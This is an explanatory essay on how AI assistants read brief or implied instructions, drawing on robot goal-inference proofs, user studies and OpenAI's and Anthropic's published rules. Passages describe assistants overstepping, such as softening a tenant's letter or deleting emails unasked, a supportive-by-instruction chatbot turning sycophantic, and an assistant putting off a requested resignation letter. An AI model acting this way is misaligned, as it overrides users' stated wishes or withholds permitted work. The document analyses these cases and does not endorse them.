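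These adjustments are better evidence of what people believe than a single request, because people change their wording as they learn about the listener. But the adjustments depend on people noticing what the robot got wrong. A robot opening the curtains at night is an obvious mistake, but people may not notice when an assistant misses a hint about tone.

### What a short prompt can tell us

A short prompt may simply be the cheapest thing to try first. Suppose that writing a request out in full takes w seconds longer than sending a short version, and that a failed attempt costs r seconds, including the time needed to notice the problem and ask again. If p is the chance that a prompt fails, and the second attempt works, the short version saves time whenever

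w > r × (p of the short prompt − p of the full prompt)

If the full prompt takes 15 seconds longer to write and a failure wastes 30 seconds, the short prompt is worth trying unless it fails at least 50 percentage points more often. A user could sensibly send it even when expecting it to fail more than half the time. In an email to a colleague, where a misunderstanding might waste an hour, it would be worth taking the extra 15 seconds to avoid even half a percentage point of added risk. The user could therefore write a much shorter message to the assistant than to the colleague while trusting the colleague more.

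The prompt data don't show which explanation is right. Later turns rose from 54 to 58 percent of sampled prompts between 2023 and 2025, which could be because users send something short and correct the result, or because they have longer conversations for other reasons.

Users may also have learned what works without forming any view of how the assistant reads. Someone who pastes a piece of code and gets a useful explanation will probably do the same next time, whether or not they think the assistant inferred their intention. People can likewise type two words into a search engine without thinking it understands them. Some fragments may even come from people who expect a literal reader and think it needs only keywords, and others from the undecided users Jo and colleagues describe.

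The wording of a prompt gives some evidence of what a user expects, but not enough to place them on the ladder. The evidence is stronger when the user would lose a lot from a misunderstanding. Someone who sends a brief instruction to an agent that is about to email 500 customers either trusts it to fill in the gaps or hasn't noticed them.

### Why experts write more

People who treat prompting as a craft appear to be moving in the opposite direction. Šekrst and Karlić describe technical users as writing longer and more literal prompts, with detailed instructions, worked examples and rules for the format of the answer. Their preliminary sample of prompts from Reddit communities where people discuss and exchange prompts showed the opposite pattern to ordinary users on the same measures.

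Experts may write detailed prompts because they distrust an assistant's inferences, or because the prompts will be reused. They have probably seen more failures, and a detailed prompt does protect against some of them. But a company may also run an expert's prompt thousands of times, repeating any misunderstanding. In the formula above, r is then very large, so the extra words are worth writing even if the assistant usually infers the right thing. The same expert may type only "to English" for a quick personal translation.

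The Reddit sample also has a selection problem. People tend to post prompts they are proud of or want help with, so the sample probably underrepresents short requests like "fix this". A fair comparison would look at experts and casual users doing the same task with the same stakes, which Šekrst and Karlić leave for future research.

The contrast is still somewhat useful to an assistant. A long prompt full of rules suggests that its writer wants the assistant to follow them and has tried to leave little to inference. A three-word prompt gives much less guidance, since its writer could expect a lot of inference or none.

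### Comparing expectations with behaviour

A direct test would ask users what they expect an assistant to do with a request, then compare their answers with what it does. The nearest study is about a chatbot's personality. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked people to design a chatbot for emotional support by writing its system prompt, the standing instructions it gets before a conversation begins. Participants then predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, formality and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing too readily). They misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse.

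Their mistakes are plausible, because instructions can have side effects that are hard to foresee. Karny and colleagues give the example of a designer who tells a chatbot to be supportive and gets one that never challenges a harmful idea. The designer has not thought about how else the model might interpret "supportive."

The figure of 11 out of 15 is less reliable than it sounds, though, because Karny and colleagues compared the designers' expectations with scores they calculated from activity inside the model, not with ratings of what the chatbot said.

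To get those scores, they had the model answer questions under opposite instructions, for instance to be warm or to be detached. The difference in its average internal activity between the two sets of answers gave them a direction for each trait. They then measured how far each designer's prompt moved the model in that direction. If a designer's prediction differed from the score, the designer may have been wrong, or the score may have been a poor guide to how the chatbot would behave. The model was also small, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and larger assistants may be easier or harder to predict.

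Using a chatbot for longer may not correct such mistakes. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), a follow-up study, had people judge a model's behaviour over a whole conversation. Those who could see a display of the model's internal activity became more accurate, while the others became more confident but not more accurate. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in Keysar's experiments.

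Neither study measured how people expect a chatbot to read a particular instruction. A researcher could do this with a fairly simple experiment, much like the one Keysar and Henly ran with ambiguous sentences. Before sending "fix the spelling in this letter to my landlord", users would say whether they expected the assistant to correct the grammar too, soften the tone or change only the spelling, and which of these they wanted. Comparing the edited letter with their answers would show whether they had predicted the assistant's reading correctly, and whether it had read too much or too little into the request.

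The same experiment could test why people write short prompts. Half of the users could retry as often as they liked, while the others would get only one attempt or pay for each extra one. If people write short prompts mainly because they trust the assistant, the users with limited attempts should write almost as little as the rest. They should give more detail if the main reason is that retrying is easy.

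## Which is worse, reading too much into an instruction or too little?

Reading too much into an instruction is usually the worse mistake when an assistant doesn't know how far ahead the user was thinking. Milli and Dragan proved a version of this for robots that learn what people want by watching them, and the case for cautious robots was even stronger in their test with human teachers. But the proof supports making moderate inferences rather than taking words at face value. It also doesn't establish how many users would have to rely on hints before an assistant should look for them.

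### The case for expecting people to teach

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers a person's goal by finding one that would make their actions sensible. The method usually assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that this assumption is wrong for someone who wants the robot's help. It models the human and the robot as partners in a game where both get the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The human then has a reason to teach, even if that means giving up some reward at first.

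In their example, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to this person and a paperclip 0.49. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that they prefer staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 at first, but the robot concludes that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

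The robot doesn't need to realise that the person is teaching. If it believes the person is working alone, it interprets one of each as no preference. If it expects teaching, it interprets the same choice as little preference. It makes 50 of each either way, so the whole gain comes from what the person did.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the robot's assumption does matter. A person wants soup, but the robot thinks they want salad. The person waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that expects people to act with its beliefs in mind reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup. A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't make this inference. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports the same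 kind of waiting in larger versions of the cooking game, although waiting would make no sense for someone cooking alone.

Fisac and colleagues call the robot that catches the hint pragmatic. With four recipes, a pragmatic robot and a simulated person who took its beliefs into account cooked the right dish 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for an ordinary robot and a simulated person who ignored its beliefs. When the simulated people made many more mistakes, the success rates fell to 29 and 24 percent, respectively.

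These comparisons change the person and the robot together, and the simulated people behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot expected. Neither team tested a robot that expects teaching with a person who isn't teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their best pairs of strategies assume the two sides can coordinate in advance, which real people and robots can't do. Two partners can also reason equally far and still misunderstand each other if they assume different conventions. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person pressing a blue button to ask for a blue object, which would work just as well if blue meant red, as long as both knew it.

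### The ranking and its proof

Milli and Dragan asked what happens when the robot is wrong about the person. They compared two kinds of human and two kinds of robot:

- The literal human (H0) pursues the goal directly.
- The literal robot (R0) infers the goal on the assumption that the human is literal.
- The pedagogic human (H1) acts in ways that help the literal robot learn the goal.
- The pedagogic robot (R1) infers the goal on the assumption that the human is pedagogic.

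Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a human and a robot share. It could be the reward they earn together or the accuracy of the robot's inference. Milli and Dragan proved that in any game with a shared payoff,

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof has one line for each inequality:

1. R1 is the best response to H1, so R0 cannot do better with H1.
2. H1 does at least as well with R0 as H0 does, because H1 has adapted to R0.
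3. R0 is the best response to H0, so R1 cannot do better with H0.

The second and fourth payoffs are for the mismatched pairs. On any task, a literal robot paired with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot paired with a literal human.

H0, R0, H1 and R1 form a chain in which each one responds to the one before. The literal robot (R0) is next to both humans. The pedagogic robot (R1) is next to the pedagogic human (H1) but three places away from the literal human (H0).

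*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among AI agents. Two agents scored points whenever they chose different options, A or B, and each agent reasoned zero, one or two steps about its partner. Pairs whose depths were one step apart scored the maximum of 75. All other pairs scored 0 when they could remember only the previous round. For instance, two one-step agents each expected the other to switch, so neither did. The one-step agent scored the maximum with both zero-step and two-step partners, much as the literal robot can work with both kinds of human.

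Mismatches lowered scores less when the agents had three options and behaved more randomly. Mismatched pairs then scored 40.5 to 66 points, and matched pairs scored 46.5 to 74. An assistant's mistake about the user may likewise matter less when several results would satisfy them. But the agents chose simultaneously and couldn't talk, so their game is only loosely comparable to following instructions.

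Milli and Dragan's first and third inequalities require the robot to respond as well as possible to the kind of human it assumes. The second requires only that a pedagogic human do no worse with the literal robot than a literal human would, so the human can still teach badly.

The second inequality can be false, however, because people can overestimate how clear they are, as the speakers in Keysar and Henly's experiment did. If a user replaces a plain instruction with a hint that the assistant misses, they do worse than a user who never thought about hints. The other two inequalities still hold, so the assistant's best policy is still to match its user, but there is no longer a general answer to which mismatch is worse.

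### A test with human teachers

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Sixty people moved through small grids of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible sets of rules. The robots had to infer from a person's route which set applied.

One group earned two cents for every point they scored. The researchers told the other group that a learner would see their route and then cross a different grid, and that they would also get the learner's points as a bonus. This teaching group more often visited several safe colours, and sometimes looped over safe tiles just to show that they were safe.

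As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with the teaching group, although that difference was not significant. The literal robot was therefore at least as good a choice for both groups.

That result conflicts with the first inequality, which holds only if the pedagogic robot responds to how people really teach. This robot responded to a model of teaching, a respectable one from cognitive science with settings that Ho and colleagues had chosen to match how people behaved. When Milli and Dragan replaced the real teachers with simulated ones who followed the model, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one.

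Perhaps some people in the teaching group weren't really teaching. The pedagogic model fit 70.0 percent of that group better than the literal model did, while the literal model fit 89.7 percent of the other group better. Milli and Dragan then simulated a teaching group in which only 70 percent of people taught. The pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

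They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two styles from one move to the next. An even mixture fitted the teaching group best overall. The pedagogic robot was 97 percent accurate when every simulated person used that mixture, but 90 percent accurate when each used the mixture that best fitted one of the real people.

This accounts for only part of the shortfall, because even at 90 percent, the pedagogic robot would have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify, and the literal robot handled these better. The experiment shows that a robot can do worse by assuming that people are teaching, even when most of them are trying to. But it covered only one task and 60 people, so it can't show that every pedagogic robot would fail like this.

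### Better predictions, worse inferences

Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people didn't improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan tried this with the mixed model, which predicted the teachers' moves far better. They then used a small example to show that a model can get better at predicting what people do while getting worse at inferring what they want.

Their example uses abstract symbols, but it works just as well with nine people who want help with a letter. Three want a narrow edit and six want a wide one. This is how many of them type each request:

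| The user wants | "Correct the spelling" | "Fix this" | "Rewrite this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow edit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A wide edit | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose an assistant can use either of two models, both of which are right about the users who want a narrow edit. The accurate model is also right about the other users, a third of whom type "fix this" and two-thirds of whom type "rewrite this". The inaccurate model reverses those proportions. The accurate model predicts the nine requests better, giving them four times the probability that the inaccurate model does.

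The assistant then infers what each user wants, starting from the assumption that both kinds of edit are equally common. Only "fix this" is ambiguous. Under the accurate model, users with either goal type it a third of the time, so the assistant gives each goal a probability of one half. The probability it gives to the true goals of all three people who typed "fix this" is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.125. Under the inaccurate model, it gives the wide edit a probability of two-thirds, and the same calculation comes to 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.148, so the assistant infers the users' goals better with the inaccurate model. (The paper's printed calculation has an extra factor of two-thirds, which is a slip.)

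The inaccurate model did better by luck. Wide edits are twice as common as narrow ones, but the assistant assumed they were equally common, and the model's error happened to offset this. When the assistant starts from the right proportions, the accurate model scores higher, at 0.148 against 0.128. Correcting one of an assistant's mistakes can therefore make its guesses worse if another mistake remains. A developer who checks only how well a model predicts what people type would not notice that the guesses had become worse.

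### How accurate does a model of people need to be?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful about improving these models. They prove that a tiny error in a robot's model of a person can lead to a huge error in the goal the robot infers, but the proof requires changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the robot sees, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

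They also found a condition that rules out such cases. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better must never cause them to switch to vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition,

average squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model of the person

The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. The error in the model is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

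Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The robot had to infer where the landing pad was from how they flew. Its inferences improved steadily as the researchers moved its model of the players from near-perfect play towards the way these people really played.

This is compatible with the letter example because the formula only sets a ceiling on the error, and the error can rise for a while as the ceiling falls. Their method also doesn't start with a belief about which goals are common, so the second mistake that caused the trouble with the letters can't occur.

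Skalse and Abate studied the same problem mathematically in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They showed that a robot has no protection against error if it assumes that people always act perfectly. It does much better if it assumes that people usually choose good options but sometimes slip. It can then still find the best course of action, as long as the person's most frequent choice in each situation is the best one.

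But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a very small error about how much someone values the future, or about how their actions affect the world, can leave even this robot with a goal almost unrelated to the true one. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one goal fits the data best, and for not establishing when their condition holds. However, Skalse and Abate's own results concern guarantees, and a guarantee fails if the robot goes wrong for even one goal. The spacecraft experiment is better evidence about ordinary cases, though it comes from a single small game.

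Simulations also suggest that it is risky to assume people are more calculating than they are. A shortsighted person may take a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. A robot that assumes they considered both will conclude that the small one is worth nearly as much to them. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrong assumptions of this kind harm a robot's inferences far more than the irrational behaviour itself does.

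*AssistanceZero* (2025) describes assistants that each learned to help with building tasks by practising with one of eight kinds of simulated person. When the researchers tested every assistant with all eight, those that had practised with the most rational partners did worst. A pedagogic robot assumes a particularly demanding kind of rationality, because it expects people to have worked out what it will infer from their actions.

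In the simulations in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), "pragmatic" learners scored 0.52 with teachers who made no special effort to teach, while literal learners scored 0.15 with the same teachers. This seems to support assuming that people are teaching. But pragmatic learners in that study have also practised recognising their own goals from their own behaviour, which makes them better at inferring goals in general, so their success is not evidence for that assumption.

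### From robots to written instructions

It would be easy to conclude from all this that an assistant should do exactly what the words say. That would be a mistake, because Milli and Dragan's literal robot already infers a purpose from what it sees. Their proof works for any two neighbouring levels, so it can start with a level-1 writer, who chooses words for a literal reader. The level-2 reader then takes the place of the literal robot, and the level-4 reader takes the place of the pedagogic one:

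U(writer 3, reader 4) ≥ U(writer 3, reader 2) ≥ U(writer 1, reader 2) ≥ U(writer 1, reader 4)

The proof gives no support to a level-0 reader. Level 2 is the best response to a level-1 writer, so a level-0 reader can't do better with that writer. It can't do better with a level-3 writer either, provided that the level-1 writer has chosen the best possible words for a literal reader:

U(writer 3, reader 2) ≥ U(writer 1, reader 2) ≥ U(writer 1, reader 0) ≥ U(writer 3, reader 0)

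The ranking doesn't show how large the differences are. In the earlier RSA example with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, they are tiny. These are the average probabilities (geometric means) that each reader gives to the object the writer meant:

| | Level-2 reader | Level-4 reader |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 writer | 0.688 | 0.687 |
| Level-3 writer | 0.708 | 0.709 |

The writer's extra care adds about 0.02, while choosing the wrong reader subtracts only about 0.001. Over-reading is nearly harmless here because the level-4 reader is only slightly more confident than the level-2 reader, and both would pick the same object.

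It does more harm when the extra inference changes what the assistant does. Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler writes, "Fix the spelling in this letter to my landlord. Do not change the numbers." The letter gives the rent and the dates of three failed repairs, and the tenant has seen software "correct" figures before. This is a cautious level-1 writer who wants nothing but the spelling changed. Here is what each reader might do:

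- The level-0 reader corrects the spelling and leaves the numbers alone.
- The level-2 reader wonders why the tenant mentioned the numbers, decides that they must be important, and also corrects only the spelling.
- The level-4 reader assumes that the tenant expected an intelligent reader, who would never alter a number while correcting spelling. The warning would then be pointless unless the job were wider, so this reader concludes that everything except the numbers may change, and softens the demand for repairs.

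The level-4 reader looks for the point of words that seem unnecessary, as Grice described. Its reasoning is sound, but it misjudges the person who wrote the request. The tenant added a restriction, and this led the reader to edit more freely. A second warning, such as "keep the dates as they are", could make this reader even more confident that the rest of the letter is open to change.

Another tenant might type the same two sentences and mean what the level-4 reader takes them to mean. This tenant wants the whole letter improved and mentions only the part that has to stay. The level-2 reader would correct the spelling but leave the letter too harsh.

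### How many users need to be pedagogic?

Milli and Dragan's ranking compares two mismatched pairs that contain different humans as well as different robots. A developer can choose the assistant but not the users. For the developer, what matters is how much an assistant gains by reading deeply when users are pedagogic, and how much it loses when they are literal:

gain = U(H1, R1) − U(H1, R0)

loss = U(H0, R0) − U(H0, R1)

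If p is the share of users who are pedagogic, the pedagogic robot does better on average when

p > loss / (gain + loss)

Suppose the four payoffs, in the order of the ranking, are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.55. The pedagogic robot then scores 0.10 more than the literal robot with a pedagogic user and 0.20 less with any other user, so it does better on average only if more than two-thirds of users are pedagogic. If half of them are, the pedagogic robot averages 0.75 and the literal robot 0.80. If 80 percent are, the averages are 0.87 and 0.83.

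Different payoffs can give a very different answer even if their ranking stays the same. Suppose the payoffs are 0.95, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. A pedagogic robot then gains 0.25 over a literal one when the user is pedagogic (0.95 instead of 0.70) and loses only 0.05 when the user is literal (0.60 instead of 0.65). It does better on average if more than one user in six is pedagogic.

The literal robot always has the better worst case, because the pedagogic robot's payoff with literal users is the lowest of the four combinations of robot and user. This is a good reason to prefer the literal robot when nobody knows what the users are like and a bad result would do serious harm. To get the best average payoff, a developer needs to know the mix of users, how much the pedagogic robot gains with pedagogic users, and how much it loses with literal ones.

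The grid experiment gives a rough idea of the mix. The pedagogic model better described 70 percent of people whom the researchers had asked and paid to teach, but only about 10 percent of the others. Most people who type a quick request to an assistant have not been asked or paid to teach. In that experiment, the pedagogic robot had no advantage even with the teaching group, so no mix of the two groups would have made it the better choice.

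### When the user cannot get through

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses building blocks to illustrate how averages can hide a serious fault in the literal robot. Two blocks are already stacked. A person adds one more, and then a robot adds another. The person wants either a wide shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, with one at the side and one on top.

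Someone who ignores the robot and wants the wide shape will put their block at the side. If they want the tall shape, they may put it in either place. Suppose the literal robot starts out believing that there is a 20 percent chance the person wants the wide shape. When it sees a block at the side, that chance rises only to 33 percent, because people who want the tall shape often put a block there too. In general, a starting belief b rises to

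2b / (1 + b)

The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts its own block on top. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side. It builds the tall shape either way, and the person has no move that would stop it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit on what the robot can learn an inference ceiling.

The pragmatic robot has no such limit. It reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have put their block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape. If it also assumes that the person is perfectly rational, it becomes certain of this whatever it believed at the start.

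Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did not test the pragmatic robot with people who aren't trying to signal anything, but the example is simple enough to work out. Suppose that 20 percent of people really do want the wide shape, and that those who ignore the robot and want the tall one start at the side half the time. These are the percentages of people who get the shape they want:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
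|---|---|---|
| People who ignore the robot | 80 | 60 |
| People who signal to it | 80 | 100 |

The figures match Milli and Dragan's ranking, and the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than half of people signal. It fails people who want the tall shape but happen to start at the side, though they can avoid this next time by starting on top. People who want the wide shape can't avoid failure with the literal robot, because it fails all of them whatever they do.

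Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore argue that pragmatic robots give people more control, even if the robot's assumptions about them are wrong. The argument is persuasive when someone uses the robot every day, because they can learn which signals work. It is weaker when someone uses the robot only once or never finds out how it interpreted their actions.

It is also weaker for written instructions, because the person with the blocks has only two possible moves, while a user can nearly always add a sentence. A tenant who wants a gentler letter can write "soften the tone too", and a level-2 reader will do it. "Correct only the spelling and change nothing else" should also work with a level-4 reader. But the user has to realise they need to say so, and a tenant who has already written "do not change the numbers" may think they have been careful enough.

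## How do current assistants read instructions, and what are they told to do?

OpenAI tells its models to look for the purpose behind a request but to leave alone whatever the user didn't ask them to change. Assistants don't do this reliably, partly because they often fail to detect that a request is incomplete. When researchers removed important details from research questions, AI agents usually went ahead without mentioning the gap. Their reports cited sources as accurately as before but often answered a somewhat different question.

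### The letter and the spirit

In the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider an instruction's wording together with its context, the intent behind it and any goals the user probably has but didn't state. An assistant that follows this rule is not a level-0 reader. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to the Model Spec, from December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to this rule.

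The same rule bars the assistant from pursuing goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, for instance, the assistant can suggest what to say, but it must not message the colleague itself.

Some messages contain no instruction. A user might paste in an error message, hoping for an explanation, or code with failing tests, hoping for a fix. OpenAI wants the assistant to work out what such a user is after. If it can't tell, it should give "a robust answer or a safe guess", state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate.

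A robust answer suits several possible users. When someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real, OpenAI prefers a reply that avoids a flat no, because the user may be a parent with a child listening. Such a reply is only slightly less useful to an adult who wanted a straight answer.

### The landlord letter under OpenAI's rules

Another of OpenAI's rules, headed "Avoid overstepping", covers the landlord letter almost exactly. An assistant asked to translate, annotate or reformat a text should not change anything the user didn't ask it to change. In a chat, it may point out that the text needs other changes. An assistant following this rule would correct the letter's spelling, leave the angry paragraph as it is, and perhaps add that the tone could put the landlord off.

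That reply works fairly well for both kinds of tenant. The one who wanted only the spelling corrected has one extra sentence to ignore. The one who hoped for a gentler letter doesn't get it straight away, but learns that the tone hasn't changed and can ask for a softer version.

OpenAI also ranks its rules by how easily a user can override them. A hint is enough to override the weakest rules, which OpenAI calls guidelines, but the stronger defaults require an explicit instruction. The rule against unrequested changes is one of these stronger defaults, so mentioning the landlord probably doesn't give the assistant permission to soften the letter. This is somewhat arguable, because the rule also calls for addressing implied intent within reason.

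Another rule could still lead the assistant to soften the letter. OpenAI tells its models to assume, unless they see evidence otherwise, that users have a weak preference for kindness. But this assumption must never override what the user has asked for, even implicitly. A tenant who has written a firm demand for repairs should get it back with the spelling corrected and the tone still firm.

### How the right reading depends on the task

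OpenAI illustrates its rules with sample replies. These are some of them, in shortened form:

| The request | The reply OpenAI wants | The reply it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Add type labels to this code and output only the code | Adds the labels and leaves a likely bug alone | Fixes the bug as well |
| Write a tweet announcing 40 percent off baked goods for Mother's Day | Offers several playful versions | Restates the offer in one line |
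| Unsubscribe me from newsletters I don't read and delete old promotional emails | Suggests showing a list first and archiving instead of deleting | Starts unsubscribing and deleting |
| Write my resignation letter, I'm quitting tomorrow | Reminds the user that they are saving for a home | Writes the letter |

In the first example, a program will probably use the output, so even a comment about the bug could cause trouble. If the same request is made in a chat, OpenAI wants the assistant to leave the bug in place but mention it. The narrow reading also lets the assistant make one small change the user didn't mention, turning a 0 into 0.0, because the labels would otherwise be wrong.

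The assistant should read the tweet request more broadly. The user hasn't written anything yet, so the assistant has no text to preserve, and a reply that only repeats the offer adds nothing. In this case, OpenAI treats reading the request too narrowly as the failure.

The email example shows that a cautious reading can differ from a literal one. The user said "deleting", so a literal reader would delete, but OpenAI wants the assistant to propose something milder because a mistake would be hard to undo. A developer who makes an assistant more literal as a safety measure could therefore increase the risk of harm.

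The resignation letter example is harder to reconcile with the rest. The user asked for a specific piece of writing, and the preferred reply puts it off because of goals the user mentioned in the past. By the same reasoning, an assistant that remembered a tenant's hope of renewing the lease could bring up the lease before correcting any spelling. The rule behind the example only requires the assistant to note the conflict briefly and then respect the user's decision, which it could also do by writing the letter and adding a warning.

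### Rules and judgment

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a constitution that describes how it wants Claude to behave. In explaining this document, it puts more weight on judgment than on rules. It wants its models to understand the reasons for good behaviour and apply broad principles, because rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. It accepts that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, and keeps absolute rules for some especially high-stakes behaviour.

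With the landlord letter, a model trained this way would have to think about why unrequested changes are a problem. The tenant will sign the letter and may not notice what has changed. That is a strong reason not to soften a demand for repairs, but a weak reason to leave "the the" in the second line, even though a repeated word isn't strictly a spelling mistake. A model that understands the reason can treat the two cases differently, but the tenant will find it harder to predict which changes the model will make.

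OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company prefers to write its defaults down. An assistant has only the current exchange to work from, and rarely has information about the user's full situation or what they will do with the result. A default is its "best guess" when the user hasn't stated a preference. People who know the default can predict what the assistant will do without writing their own instructions each time.

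This is a good argument, but it depends on users knowing the defaults. Most people probably learn them from the assistant's behaviour, and a tenant whose letter comes back with the same angry paragraph may not realise that the assistant left it alone on principle. The two companies also differ less than their emphasis suggests. OpenAI doesn't expect rules to cover everything, and says that more autonomous systems will increasingly need broader skills, such as keeping track of what a user wants over time.

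### When the model changes

A user who has learned how one model interprets instructions may have to relearn this for the next model. OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May 2025 and described it as "even stronger at precise instruction following" than GPT-4o. OpenAI removed both models nine months later, according to its release notes.

A model can follow instructions precisely without reading them literally, by staying within every limit in a request while taking its purpose into account. But a user who usually leaves things out could get worse results from a model that reads requests more literally, and would have no obvious way to know why.

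Developers who build on OpenAI's models get more help with this. In July 2026, OpenAI replaced its general prompting advice with separate guides for eight models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6, according to Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026). This suggests that wording that works well for one model may need to change for another. Few people who want help with a letter are likely to read a guide first.

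They may benefit more from seeing how the model has understood the request before it finishes. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026, can show a plan at the start so that the user can redirect it while it works. A tenant who read "I'll correct the spelling and soften the tone" could tell it not to change the tone.

Models also depart from the rules their developers write. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the document or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also do the right thing in training for the wrong reason, and then behave differently in new situations.

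*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to look for such departures. OpenAI reports that newer models do broadly better than older ones, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by recent rules. The tests cover as many rules as possible with a small number of examples, so they are better suited to finding rules that a model hasn't learned than to measuring how often it misreads ordinary requests.

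### Recognising an implied request

Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, tested how well models recognise indirect messages like "I don't know how to start this assignment". They wrote 30 messages, each implying a wish for information, guidance, or acknowledgement of a feeling.

Fifty-one people and five language models sorted the messages into these three groups. GPT-4o agreed with the most popular human answer on 26 of the 30 messages, GPT-4 on 22 and GPT-3.5 on 10, which is no better than guessing. On a typical message, 72 percent of the people chose the most popular answer, so GPT-4o probably matched the majority more often than most individuals did.

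In a second experiment, 84 people rated replies to the same messages on a scale from 1 to 5. For half of the replies, Hota and Jokinen had told the model which kind of message it was answering. These are the average gains from telling it:

| What the message implied | Gain in relevance | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| A wish for information | 0.21 (not statistically clear) | 0.07 (not statistically clear) |
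| A wish for guidance | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| A feeling | 0.36 | 0.33 |

People therefore liked the replies a little more when the model was given the purpose of the message. In that condition, the model always received the label the researchers had in mind and didn't have to infer anything. The result therefore doesn't show that models should search harder for hints. A model that infers the purpose will sometimes be wrong, and a wrong guess might worsen a reply more than a right one improves it.

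In a third experiment, 29 people compared the two replies side by side and picked the one from the better-informed model 68 percent of the time. That figure is probably too high for ordinary messages, because Hota and Jokinen drew the ten pairs from cases where individual ratings of the two replies differed by more than 2 points.

The models in these experiments are old, and newer ones probably recognise implied requests at least as well as GPT-4o did. Every message implied something, so the experiments test whether models miss implied meaning much more than whether they read too much into a message. The main exception is the messages about feelings. Someone who writes "I feel so relieved today" may just want a friendly reply, and a model that responded with tips for staying relaxed would be reading too much into it.

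### Questions that rely on a picture

Users also leave things out when they think the assistant can see what they mean. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son et al., 2026) studied this using 653 questions that people had posted with pictures in Korean online communities. One person who had taken down a hook posted a picture of the part that was left and asked, "How do I remove this?"

Choi and colleagues paired each question with a version that spelled out the missing information. The question about the hook became one about how to remove the metal fitting left after someone detaches a white hook hanger from the ceiling. The better wording raised GPT-5's score from 48 to 58 percent and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano's from 21 to 43 percent.

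They also let two of the models search the web. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Original question | Original question with web search | Explicit question without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2 | 51.1 | 53.0 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that searching can't make up for what users leave unsaid. Their figures support a weaker claim, because search brought at least three-quarters as much improvement as the better wording did. But search may have helped by supplying facts the models lacked, without helping them understand the question.

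The explicit versions also gave the models facts beyond the user's intention. In one example, a player asked whether there were more baby dragons than the three in the picture. The rewritten question named the game, *Genshin Impact*, and the quest. A model that understood what the player wanted but didn't recognise the game would also do better with the rewritten question. This may help explain why the smallest model gained the most.

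The scores don't show how often assistants fail with everyday questions, either. Choi and colleagues removed questions that earlier models could answer easily, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5. The comparison between the two versions still shows that users can get much worse answers by assuming that a picture makes their meaning obvious.

### Reports that answer a different question

A wrong guess matters more when the assistant works from it for a long time. Deep research agents search the web, read what they find and write long reports with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested what these agents do when the user leaves out something important.

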